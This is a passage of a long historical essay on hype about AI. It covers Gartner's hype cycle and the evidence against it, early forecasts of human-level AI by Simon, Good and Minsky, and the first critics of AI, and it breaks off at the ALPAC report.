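# Hype about AI and how it distorts judgement of progress

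## What hype about AI is, and what people argue from it

In the late 1950s and 1960s, several founders of artificial intelligence (AI) research predicted that machines would match the human mind within a few decades, but none did in that time. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems achieved results that nearly all forecasters had expected much later.

Hype means public claims about a technology that go beyond what the evidence supports at the time. A claim can therefore be hype and still come true by luck, and a prediction can fail without having been hype.

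Some writers define hype partly by its motive. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023), a paper about quantum computing in the classroom, defines it as optimistic coverage meant to excite a mostly non-expert audience, ranging from uncertain but well-founded predictions to the absurd. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, also treats it as talk designed to persuade. Defining hype by the evidence for a claim leaves the motive open, which helps here because the motives of AI's promoters are in dispute.

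Much of the argument concerns human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can. It is also called strong AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though the meanings of these terms vary. Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as a system that could perform any intellectual function a human can, and possibly go further. In a history of AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a much more demanding description from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at everything intellectual.

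### Three kinds of claim

People who talk about AI progress often don't distinguish between what a system can do now, when a capability will arrive, and how that capability will change the economy.

Suppose a company announces that its program writes working software from a plain description. Anyone with access can test this by running the program, though people may disagree about whether the test was fair. If the company adds that the program will replace a whole engineering team by a given year, people can judge that forecast only by trends, theories and the forecaster's record until the year arrives. A forecast that software firms will halve their staff can fail even if the program works perfectly, because firms have to find a use for it, pay for it and reorganise around it.

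In 1960, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, predicted that within twenty years machines would be technically able to do any work a man can do. The date was badly wrong, but Simon treated the economic effect as a separate question. As Muehlhauser points out, Simon went on to argue that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, meaning those where the machines' lead in productivity was smallest. These included some manual work in rough surroundings and some face-to-face services. Later writers tend to quote only the technical forecast, which leads readers to think, wrongly, that Simon also predicted the end of human work.

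Disappointment with AI can also be about different things. In October 2026 the technology consultancy Gartner (2026) reported that investment in AI remained strong while the value firms got from it was uneven. This is evidence about AI's economic effect, but very weak evidence about what the systems can do, and weaker still about when human-level AI will arrive. Similarly, according to Muehlhauser's history, the AI boom of the early 1980s seems to have been mostly about expert systems, which were narrow programs built for commercial use, and few experts of that period discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Any disappointment that followed that boom was therefore about a different promise from the one made in the 1960s.

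### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known picture of how hype behaves is also Gartner's. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a book chapter on hype in the digital economy, traces the "hype cycle" to the Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn, who introduced it in 1995. The consultant Howard Fosdick claims to have created an earlier "hype curve", and complains in RexxInfo's *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* that Gartner often failed to credit it. Gartner's chart is a single line that climbs steeply, drops, then climbs again more gently and levels off. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes what happens along it.

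The line starts at the technology trigger: a breakthrough, a public demonstration or a press release that attracts publicity. At this point there are usually laboratory prototypes and nothing a customer could use. The press then explains the technology and speculates about its importance, and the first products appear, expensive and awkward. (Linden and Fenn's example is the Bluetooth headset of 2002, which sold for $200 although the chip inside would soon cost about $5.)

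At the peak of inflated expectations, many small vendors enter the market to profit from the attention. Many firms look into the technology but most do not act, so publicity is greatest when almost nobody has adopted it. Faults in the early products then become visible, and press coverage turns negative. In the trough of disillusionment, some early trials fail publicly, vendors merge or close, and the media lose interest, while the remaining vendors keep improving their products based on what they learn from customers. On the slope of enlightenment, second- and third-generation products arrive and firms work out what the technology is good for. Adoption at the start of this phase is often well under 5 percent of the potential market. By the plateau of productivity, when mainstream buyers adopt the technology, it has reached roughly 30 percent.

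Linden and Fenn thought most technologies follow this path because people react to new ones in the same way. People become more enthusiastic about a technology than its performance justifies, lose that enthusiasm when it disappoints them, and regain it once the product has improved. Linden and Fenn expected an ordinary technology to take five to eight years to complete the path and a slow one to take a decade or two.

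Gartner's 2003 account also listed many exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies work but stay on hold for lack of demand, and others die before they reach the plateau. "Phoenix" technologies cycle repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment, and AI is one of the examples. So even by Gartner's own account, AI did not fit the simple curve of one peak, one trough and a steady climb to usefulness.

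### Whether technologies follow the curve

With that many exceptions, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the model. The vertical axis has also changed, from visibility in Linden and Fenn's chart to expectations in Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024). A researcher can estimate visibility by counting news stories or web searches, but expectations are harder to measure. A technology can be in the news every day because people have stopped believing in it, so heavy coverage doesn't imply high expectations.

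Academic support for the hype cycle model is thin. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) observed that the model's popularity with corporate clients seemed to be taken as proof that it works, while researchers had had little success verifying it by measurement. The paper offered a theory of why hype-shaped curves might arise and found qualitative agreement in publication data on organic light-emitting diodes, a display technology, but this was one case chosen from many tests. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) reviewed the evidence on the model in *The hype cycle model*, and Belsunces Gonçalves cites their review for the criticism that the model is inaccurate and simplistic.

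The most direct check of the hype cycle used Gartner's own yearly charts. In December 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, published a retrospective whose opening appears in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, object-oriented programming had become ordinary, "emergent computing" had dropped out of public view, and speech recognition had taken decades longer to mature than expected. Mullany also went through every emerging-technologies chart from 2000 to 2016. Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes his conclusion that the median technology does not follow the cycle. His firm, Icon Ventures, summed up the record of Gartner's placements as "Not that well." Mullany thought the model appeals to people because their memory is biased. They think of technologies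 they use today, recall that these were oversold at first, and assume that most technologies follow the same pattern.

*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), however, cites a study of 151 technologies as showing that most pass through all five stages. In that study, *Picking the ICT technology winners*, Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen calculated six indices, including a ranking index, from Gartner's charts of 2008 to 2017. Those charts are weak evidence for the curve, because Gartner's analysts place every technology on it by a consensus judgement of its hype and maturity, so none can trace a different shape. Mullany's charts have the same defect, which favours the model, yet the median technology still failed to conform. Mullany's result also needs caution, because a technology can vanish from the chart when analysts lose interest in it, even if it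 has not failed.

On this evidence, the curve describes what happened to some technologies, and a technology's position on it is a well-informed consultancy's opinion. Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* reports that the 2024 chart showed generative AI, which produces text, images or code, entering the trough, with the plateau two to five years off. Autonomous agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, were still climbing towards the peak. These placements are judgements about buyers and their expectations, not measurements of what the systems could do.

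### How a promise creates pressure to promise more

Sociologists who work in the sociology of expectations study what effect a promise about a technology has during the years when nobody can check it. They treat promises as part of how a technology gets built. In 1993 Harro van Lente described this process as a promise-requirement cycle.

Hype begins with a general promise from a researcher or a founder. Interested funders, customers and governments turn the promise into requirements, such as a prototype by a certain date or a certain level of performance. The work attracts money and staff, whose jobs soon depend on the promise staying credible. The backers then compare progress with the requirements. Success brings more money and usually a bigger promise. After a shortfall, the promoters have to explain what happened, and they can lower the promise or postpone it. Lowering it is difficult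 because a laboratory that promises less than its rivals risks losing funds and staff to them. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that investors are also under pressure, because they fear missing an opportunity that seems about to close.

Nobody in this process has to lie, because each participant may believe the promise or merely think that everyone else does. Either way, the money can pay for work that brings an inflated claim closer to the truth. For that reason, the sociologists do not treat hype simply as an error to correct.

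Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hype is more resilient when a technology's uses are vague or general, drawing on *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013), which looked at how hype differs between technologies. After a disappointment, promoters of a broad technology can change the product, the name or the expected use, options that promoters of a technology with one narrow purpose don't have. AI has a very wide range of uses, so its promoters can make these changes.

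Gartner's chart has become part of the hype process it describes. Fenn told interviewers for *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* that it began as a warning to buyers. According to the chapter, it later became a tool for timing investments, with the trough as a possible moment to buy in. The chapter adds that young companies learned to shape their claims to suit the analysts who would judge them, but acknowledges that researchers have yet to show how far this has changed firms' decisions.

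### Self-interest and honest error

People may overstate what AI can do or will soon do because they benefit from it. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hype always benefits some actors and harms others, and that the technology industry uses it deliberately to secure money and political influence. The paper calls hype about AGI "deep hype", a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date. Nobody can test such a promise now, so it keeps attracting attention and investment for much longer than an ordinary product launch could. Venture capital, which funds young companies in the hope of a few enormous returns, is well suited to such promises. On this view, it is no coincidence that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, is also a venture capitalist.

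The argument rests on statements and documents from prominent advocates of AGI. These can show who gains from a claim and how hard it is to test, but not that it is false, since people also profit from saying true things. They are also weak evidence of what the speakers privately believed. The term "deep hype" does not fit every prediction. Simon, for example, set a limit of twenty years, so anyone could check his prediction in 1980.

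Muehlhauser's history gives more support to honest error. Some early researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect, so they took progress at chess for progress towards everything else. Many also expected to find out within years how people think. Both beliefs were wrong, but neither was obviously foolish, and Muehlhauser was unsure whether the critics of the time would have persuaded a contemporary reader. The researchers' later conduct also supports this explanation. After about 1973 few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and in the 1980s some of the older ones warned younger colleagues against overclaiming, which means stating a capability or a prediction more strongly than the evidence allows. People who had only been selling something would have had less reason to give such warnings, though a sceptic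 could reply that the old promises no longer sold by then.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) takes a position between these. It argues that many AI terms have a narrow technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. A speaker can benefit from the everyday meaning with the public and retreat to the technical one when challenged, a practice the paper calls "glosslighting". One example is "reasoning". The paper that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, left open whether the model actually reasons, yet its title states that the method elicits reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues call such usage strategic because its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, but they say the speaker need not intend to deceive. They trace the habit to the beginning of the field, when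 John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 as a label that would attract attention and funding for a summer workshop. Their examples establish the double meanings well, but it is harder to establish through an analysis of language how much investment results from the choice of words.

These explanations can all be true of different people, or of one person at different times, but they lead readers to check different things. A reader who blames self-interest will look first at what the speaker has to sell, while one who blames honest error will look at the reasoning, even when the speaker has nothing to gain.

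### The appeal to the hype cycle

Muehlhauser undertook the study partly because people were arguing that AI had been repeatedly over-hyped and that projections at the time were therefore probably too optimistic as well. This argument is the appeal to the hype cycle, though it does not depend on Gartner's five stages. The full argument is as follows.

1. Since the 1950s, prominent AI researchers and companies have repeatedly made claims about AI that proved false, above all that human-level AI would arrive by a date which then passed without it.
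2. Whatever caused those false claims, whether self-interest, honest error or the pressure to promise, still acts on the people who make claims about AI today.
3. When claims of a certain kind have often failed, and the causes of failure persist, a new claim of that kind deserves less belief than its author asks for.
4. The present claim is of that kind.

Therefore, the present claim deserves less belief than its author asks for.

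A bolder version does rely on Gartner's curve. Its proponents add that the current enthusiasm is a peak and that a trough must follow in the form of another "AI winter", a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall after expectations are disappointed. They are therefore making a forecast, whereas proponents of the plain version only call for a discount, without saying how large.

Anyone who uses either version has to decide what "of that kind" covers in the fourth premise. It might cover every optimistic statement about AI, only predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, or only claims from people with something to sell.

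## The first predictions of human-level machines, 1956 to 1973

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI came from Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. Writers have often quoted these forecasts loosely, so the exact wording and dates matter.

| Year | Who | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon, with Allen Newell | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 |
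| 1959 | Good | "A really useful artificial brain" | About 1972 to 1989, if within a century |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
| 1962 | Good | A machine that can design a better machine | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 |
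| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

### The forecasts in context

The founders' first plan was more modest than any of these predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) recounts how McCarthy, Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed the summer workshop held at Dartmouth College in 1956. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language. They gave no date for human-level AI.

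On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the text as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He made four forecasts for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Simon also said that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future", but he gave no date for this.

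Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence Simon offered. One program had learned to tell the letter O from A. Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written another that proved theorems in logic. A computer in Illinois composed counterpoint, another elsewhere designed small electric motors, and one played a fair game of checkers. Simon warned the audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

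That is thin support for four ten-year deadlines. The chess deadline passed thirty years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Some people who knew chess doubted the forecast from the start. In Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, one chess expert recalls reading about the program behind the forecast and laughing, though the recollection dates from long afterwards and gets the year of the talk wrong.

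Simon's 1960 forecast of machines capable of "any work that a man can do" is harder to judge. Muehlhauser doubts that it was about human-level AI, because Simon went on to describe jobs that people would keep. But people can have a comparative advantage even where machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine is ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping and twice as productive at digging. If machines are scarce, an employer does best to use them for bookkeeping and have people dig. The passage on jobs is therefore weak evidence that Simon was predicting anything less than human-level AI.

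Good was the most explicit about his uncertainty. In a report on a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, he first guessed that human-level machines would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if they came within a century at all, which he thought more likely than not. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) named 1978, "for what it is worth", and put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He added that he might be wrong, and that people might have to settle for machines that searched stores of information, translated languages and wrote uninspired poetry at great speed.

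By 1970 Good's estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. This was sixteen years later than his estimate of eight years before, so he had learned something from the slow progress and was not just predicting the same number of years ahead. Even so, 2004, the last year in his range, passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

Minsky's published statements were vaguer. In 1961, at 33, he wrote that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within our lifetime, and that he believed Simon agreed. In 1967 he dropped the "may" and wrote that he was convinced few parts of the intellect would lie outside the machine's reach within a generation. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that means the 1990s.

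### Why the forecasts seemed reasonable

The researchers who took chess for the core of human intellect did so because they believed that a few principles underlay all intelligent behaviour. They thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other problems. On this view, a computer chess champion in 1967 would have been a large part of the way to general intelligence.

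Simon's argument would have failed even if his date had been right. According to IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*, his own chess programs modelled the highly selective search of a human player, while others later built more powerful programs that used massive computing power to make up for their lack of chess knowledge. Deep Blue won this way and could only play chess. If a similar machine had won in 1967, Simon's prediction about chess would have been correct, but the win would not have brought his "visible future" any closer.

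A second assumption was that what is hard for people is hard for machines. Computers could already do long calculations that only very able people could do, so understanding an English sentence, which any child can do, seemed no harder. Armstrong and colleagues argue that nobody in 1955 had solid grounds for thinking otherwise. They also point out that the Dartmouth organisers had a record of building simple models of complicated problems and improving them until they were useful. It was natural to expect that this approach would also work for intelligence.

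One weak point in the early predictions was visible at the time. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected human-level AI from machines of roughly that size had to believe that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. Minsky came close to saying so in 1961. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas.

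Good reasoned almost the opposite way from the chess enthusiasts. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, only about a million of them in human form, so he concluded that most of the difficulty lay in the earlier stages. He thought the main problem was to give a machine as much potential intelligence as a small lizard has, even though a lizard could never play draughts. Matching a human baby's potential would then cost many times more, and matching a baby Newton's only a little more than that. This looks shrewd now, since perception and movement turned out to be much harder for computers than board games. But nobody had built the lizard-level machine, and Good expected quick progress because programming techniques were improving fast.

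Most of these arguments infer from a small success that the whole problem can be solved. In 1982 a *Fortune* journalist, whom Muehlhauser quotes, called this the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple system work and assume it is the beginning of a useful, intelligent one. Sometimes it is, depending on how quickly the amount of work required grows as the problem gets larger.

### Why the demonstrations did not scale

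A chess program of the 1950s chose its move by looking ahead. It considered its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. These possibilities form a tree, and the number of choices at each point is the branching factor, $b$. If the program looks $d$ moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, the tree has $b^d$ lines of play.

A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position. The table applies this figure to a computer that examines a million lines a second, far faster than any machine of the time.

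| Moves ahead | Lines of play | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years |

Each additional move multiplies the work by 35, so looking eight moves ahead takes 1.5 million times as much work as looking four ahead. A program that manages four moves is therefore much further from eight than it appears. A computer a thousand times as fast can search only about two moves further.

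The Dartmouth organisers wrote that exhaustive search was inefficient, and Simon's 1957 talk was about the remedy, heuristics, or rules of thumb for ignoring most of the tree. If a rule picks the three most promising moves in every position, an eight-move search shrinks from 2.3 trillion lines to 6,561.

The rule may discard the right move. If it keeps the right move nine times out of ten, and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that the entire best line survives is $0.9^8$, or 43 percent, over eight moves and 12 percent over twenty. Longer problems therefore need better rules, which require knowledge of the subject. A programmer could supply enough of this knowledge for a small puzzle, but Simon and Newell were relying on the study of human thinking to supply it soon for all other problems.

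The logic program written by Allen Newell and his colleagues searched for proofs by applying chains of axioms. It proved a few simple theorems, but then its searches rapidly became far too slow, according to Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*. Newell spent much of the rest of his career on such limits. *Allen Newell* (1997), a National Academy of Sciences memoir, recounts his efforts to overcome the inflexibilities that kept the early programs from growing into a general theory of the mind.

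Besides the difficulty of search, the programs of 1963 lacked any notion of what a text meant, and faster computers would not have given them one. Shannon wrote that year that first-rate machine translation would probably need some primitive notion of the text's meaning, which might take considerable time and innovation.

### The perceptron in the newspapers

Some of the period's most extravagant claims came from the press. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt took a different approach from Simon and Newell with his perceptron, a machine that learned from examples. A grid of sensors sent signals through random connections to a layer of units. Those units sent signals to others that gave the answer, such as which of two categories an image belonged to. When the answer was wrong, the machine altered its connections.

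In 1958 *The New York Times* ran a short item on the perceptron, deep inside the paper. According to The Conversation, the reporter cited the US Navy as saying that the perceptron would lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt's technical aim was narrower. He wanted a system that could see a limited sample of some class of forms and then recognise any member of that class, such as a man in any posture or costume. This was very ambitious for 1958, but an experimenter could test it.

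The evidence available to specialists that year was poor. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the report of his IBM lecture, Good (1959) passed on what two colleagues had told him about a recent symposium. Rosenblatt had said there that his new mathematical work replaced his earlier work, and that the new work was also incorrect. The perceptron therefore had to be judged by experiments, and as far as Good knew, nobody had yet reported these properly. His account is second-hand, but he was interested in perceptrons and had no obvious reason to disparage them.

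The newspaper forecast was hype because nothing anyone had shown in 1958 supported it. But it was partly right, since today's neural networks, which descend from the perceptron, can recognize images and produce speech and text. A reader who dismissed the Navy's claim would have judged the evidence correctly but might still have been wrong about the method.

### The quotation Minsky denied

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, and that it would then educate itself and reach genius level within months. According to Darrach, other researchers thought this a little hopeful and commonly estimated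 fifteen years.

Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office although he had never seen it move. The team was changing computers during his visit and gave no demonstrations.

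Muehlhauser lists other errors that anyone can check. Darrach spelled the robot's name "Shaky" and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

These problems make the article a bad source for quotations, but they don't show that Minsky was cautious in 1970. He later recalled having agreed with McCarthy's quip that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could not find him endorsing it before 1981, or McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal either. Minsky's 1967 forecast is a better example of early overclaiming, because it is optimistic enough and appears in his own published writing.

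Many writers still repeat the *Life* version. An article in The Conversation that warns readers to remember past failures attributes the claim to Minsky without mentioning that he denied it. This makes the founders look more foolish than they were, by replacing a forecast of about a generation with one of a few years.

### What the rest of the field expected

Simon, Good and Minsky were not typical of people who worked with computers. Most early publications on AI contain no forecast of human-level machines, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Shannon, though an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, did say in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked Minsky how long his predictions would take to come true,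 and whether he would live to see it.

The only survey from the period dates from 1972, seven years after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus first attacked the field's claims and a year before the mathematician James Lighthill's critical report to the British government. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers with adult human-level intelligence. Within 20 years, said 27 percent. Another 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

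Nearly three-quarters of the 67 people surveyed in 1972 did not expect human-level machines by 1992. Armstrong and colleagues take this as a hint that experts who choose to publish predictions differ from the rest of their field, though they stress that the survey is a single data point. It also came late. The chess deadline had passed and the US government had stopped funding machine translation, so some of the 67 may have been more hopeful ten years earlier. Nobody asked them how confident they were, and Muehlhauser knows of no other survey on the question until 2005.

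The survey is evidence against the common belief that the whole field expected human-level AI within a few years. But most respondents were still too optimistic, as about 59 percent expected it within fifty years, or by 2022.

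## How the field received its first critics, 1961 to 1976

The founders' forecasts soon attracted public criticism. The critics included a librarian, a philosopher, a committee advising the US government, an expert on fluid dynamics and, by 1976, the programmer who wrote one of the field's best-known programs. Some argued badly. Others identified real weaknesses in the programs of the day but claimed more than they had shown, so AI researchers could rebut the exaggerated claims without addressing the weaknesses.

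### Taube and Gödel's theorem

Mortimer Taube was a librarian with a doctorate in philosophy. His book *Computers and Common Sense* (1961) used a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel had published in 1931 to argue against machine intelligence. *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas, 1961) gave a better-known version of the argument.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic. G amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself, so a consistent system cannot prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas reasoned that a computer is a formal system in physical form, so it cannot prove its own G. A person looking at the system from outside can see that G is true, so he concluded that people can do something no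 machine can.

The weak step is the claim that the person can see that G is true. Nobody can conclude this without first establishing that the system is consistent. That may be possible for simple arithmetic, but no one knows how to do it for a program complicated enough to match a human mind. The person knows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines*, concluded that Lucas's reasoning begs the question and implies that Lucas is inconsistent.

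Armstrong and colleagues point out that the argument also assumes a real program behaves like an ideal reasoner who instantly proves everything the axioms imply. A program might instead resemble a person, who makes mistakes and recovers from them. Even if the argument were sound, they note, it would put no limit on how well a machine could perform, and a computer might still translate Russian or win at chess.

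Taube's other arguments were no better. Muehlhauser observes that he never explained why Gödel's theorem would rule out an intelligent machine but not an intelligent brain. Taube also seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, but admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers.

*Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024) highlights a stronger part of Taube's book. Taube objected to scientists accepting an explanation merely because it could be true and nothing ruled it out. Some AI researchers did reason roughly this way. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman introduced an anthology of AI papers by saying that nobody had ever demonstrated an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human-level intelligence. But the lack of such a demonstration is very weak evidence that machines will reach that level soon.

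### What Dreyfus argued

Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, hired him to evaluate its AI work, which Newell and Simon headed. Brey (2001) recounts that the contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. Paul Armer, who had expected an impartial review, disliked the result and delayed it before deciding that his dislike was no reason to suppress it.

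Dreyfus (1965) began *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* by reviewing progress in four areas. In game playing, problem solving and language translation, he found early success on easy cases, then confident forecasts, then much slower progress. The fourth area, pattern recognition, had never had easy early successes. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, now called the outlook for high-quality translation without human help "grim".

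Dreyfus thought the programs had stalled because they worked through lists of possibilities, which people mostly avoid doing. He described three human abilities the programs lacked.

The first was "fringe consciousness", a vague awareness of many things at once. Newell and Simon had asked a chess player to think aloud, and the player noticed that an enemy rook was undefended before calculating any moves. Dreyfus argued that cues from all over the board had made one area look interesting, so the player started calculating there without first checking every piece in turn.

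People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by ignoring minor differences at first. The programmers had decided in advance which of its twelve operations made important changes, classing eight as essential and four as inessential, so they had supplied the insight themselves. This is the best of Dreyfus's examples because it rests on the programmers' own description of their work rather than on guesses about how chess players think.

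The last ability was "ambiguity tolerance", which lets people make words only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation. A child looks for a toy box and finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a computer all such knowledge, since there is no end to the facts that might matter.

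AI researchers could answer that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a digital computer could in principle simulate it. Dreyfus accepted this but denied that it helped them. A chemical solution settles into equilibrium without solving the equations that describe the process. A brain might likewise do something without going through the steps a computer could use to calculate it.

He therefore predicted that programs would do well at rote association and at simple formal tasks such as logic and checkers, but would make only limited progress at chess and other complex formal tasks. Everyday activities such as understanding language would remain out of reach, and significant developments there would need "computers of an entirely different sort". He suspected that programs were already near the limit of what they could do.

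Dreyfus made one claim about the programs of 1965 and another about digital computers in general, and he often switched between them without saying so. Muehlhauser charitably reads "digital computer" to mean one programmed with explicit symbols and rules, but Armstrong and colleagues think the text does say that progress was bounded. Today's translation systems run on digital computers and usually pick the right sense of "pen", so the general claim was wrong. But they learned to do this from huge quantities of text, without anyone writing out the facts about pens and boxes, which fits Dreyfus's criticism of the methods of his time.

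### Papert's reply

Newell and Simon criticised Dreyfus's paper vigorously, according to Brey. The most detailed reply came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert accused Dreyfus of two main fallacies.

Papert called one of Dreyfus's arguments the "superhuman human" fallacy. Dreyfus had written that a machine betting on horses could never consider every relevant fact, such as whether a horse was allergic to goldenrod, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that people miss such facts too. A machine that sometimes fails where some person succeeds may still be as good as most people.

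The other was the "unthinkable" fallacy, which consists in declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot imagine it. Dreyfus had argued that a computer would go round in circles when interpreting a sentence, since each word's meaning depends on the others. Papert answered with two equations:

$$x + y = 101, \qquad x - y = 99$$

Here, too, each unknown depends on the other, yet anyone who knows school algebra can find that $x = 100$ and $y = 1$. The example refutes the claim that mutual dependence makes a problem insoluble, but it does not show that anyone knew an equivalent method for English.

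Papert also caught Dreyfus in a serious arithmetic error. Dreyfus had said that a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. With about seven legal moves in a position, that means $7^{20}$, or 80 quadrillion, lines of play, which would take a computer about 2,500 years at a million a second. Dreyfus had used this supposed ability to explain why checkers could be programmed and chess could not, so the mistake damaged his theory as well as his reputation.

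Papert answered the charge of stagnation by saying that Dreyfus had relied mostly on the 1963 anthology of early papers and missed later work. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems stated in English, and Adolfo Guzman's separated a line drawing into solid objects. These were real advances, but each program worked only in a narrow setting, as Dreyfus would have predicted. Papert had a stronger example in machines that read print. Dreyfus had treated their slow arrival as a sign of deep difficulty. Papert said the obstacle was cost, since the machine had to be cheaper than a typist, and that several dozen kinds were by then on sale.

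Dreyfus had also accused Simon of hiding his failures at computer chess, and Papert showed that this was unfair. Dreyfus complained of a silence that ended in October 1962 with a misleadingly cheerful article. Four months later, a paper from the same group called the existing chess programs mediocre, and Dreyfus had quoted that paper himself. But Papert, writing two months after Simon's ten-year deadline for a computer chess champion had expired, went further and said that the field's leaders, Simon above all, could more easily be accused of understating their achievements and prospects.

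Papert said he was debating only the quality of Dreyfus's arguments, not the conclusions. A reader could therefore accept nearly all of Papert's corrections and still not know whether progress would be fast or slow. He did say that a truly intelligent system would have to be large, and that the main constraints were money and talented people. This was more cautious than Simon's or Minsky's outlook.

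### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Several critics of machine translation had worked on it themselves, so its supporters could not dismiss them as unqualified. In 1964 US government agencies that funded the research asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Labs chaired it, and Oettinger was a member.

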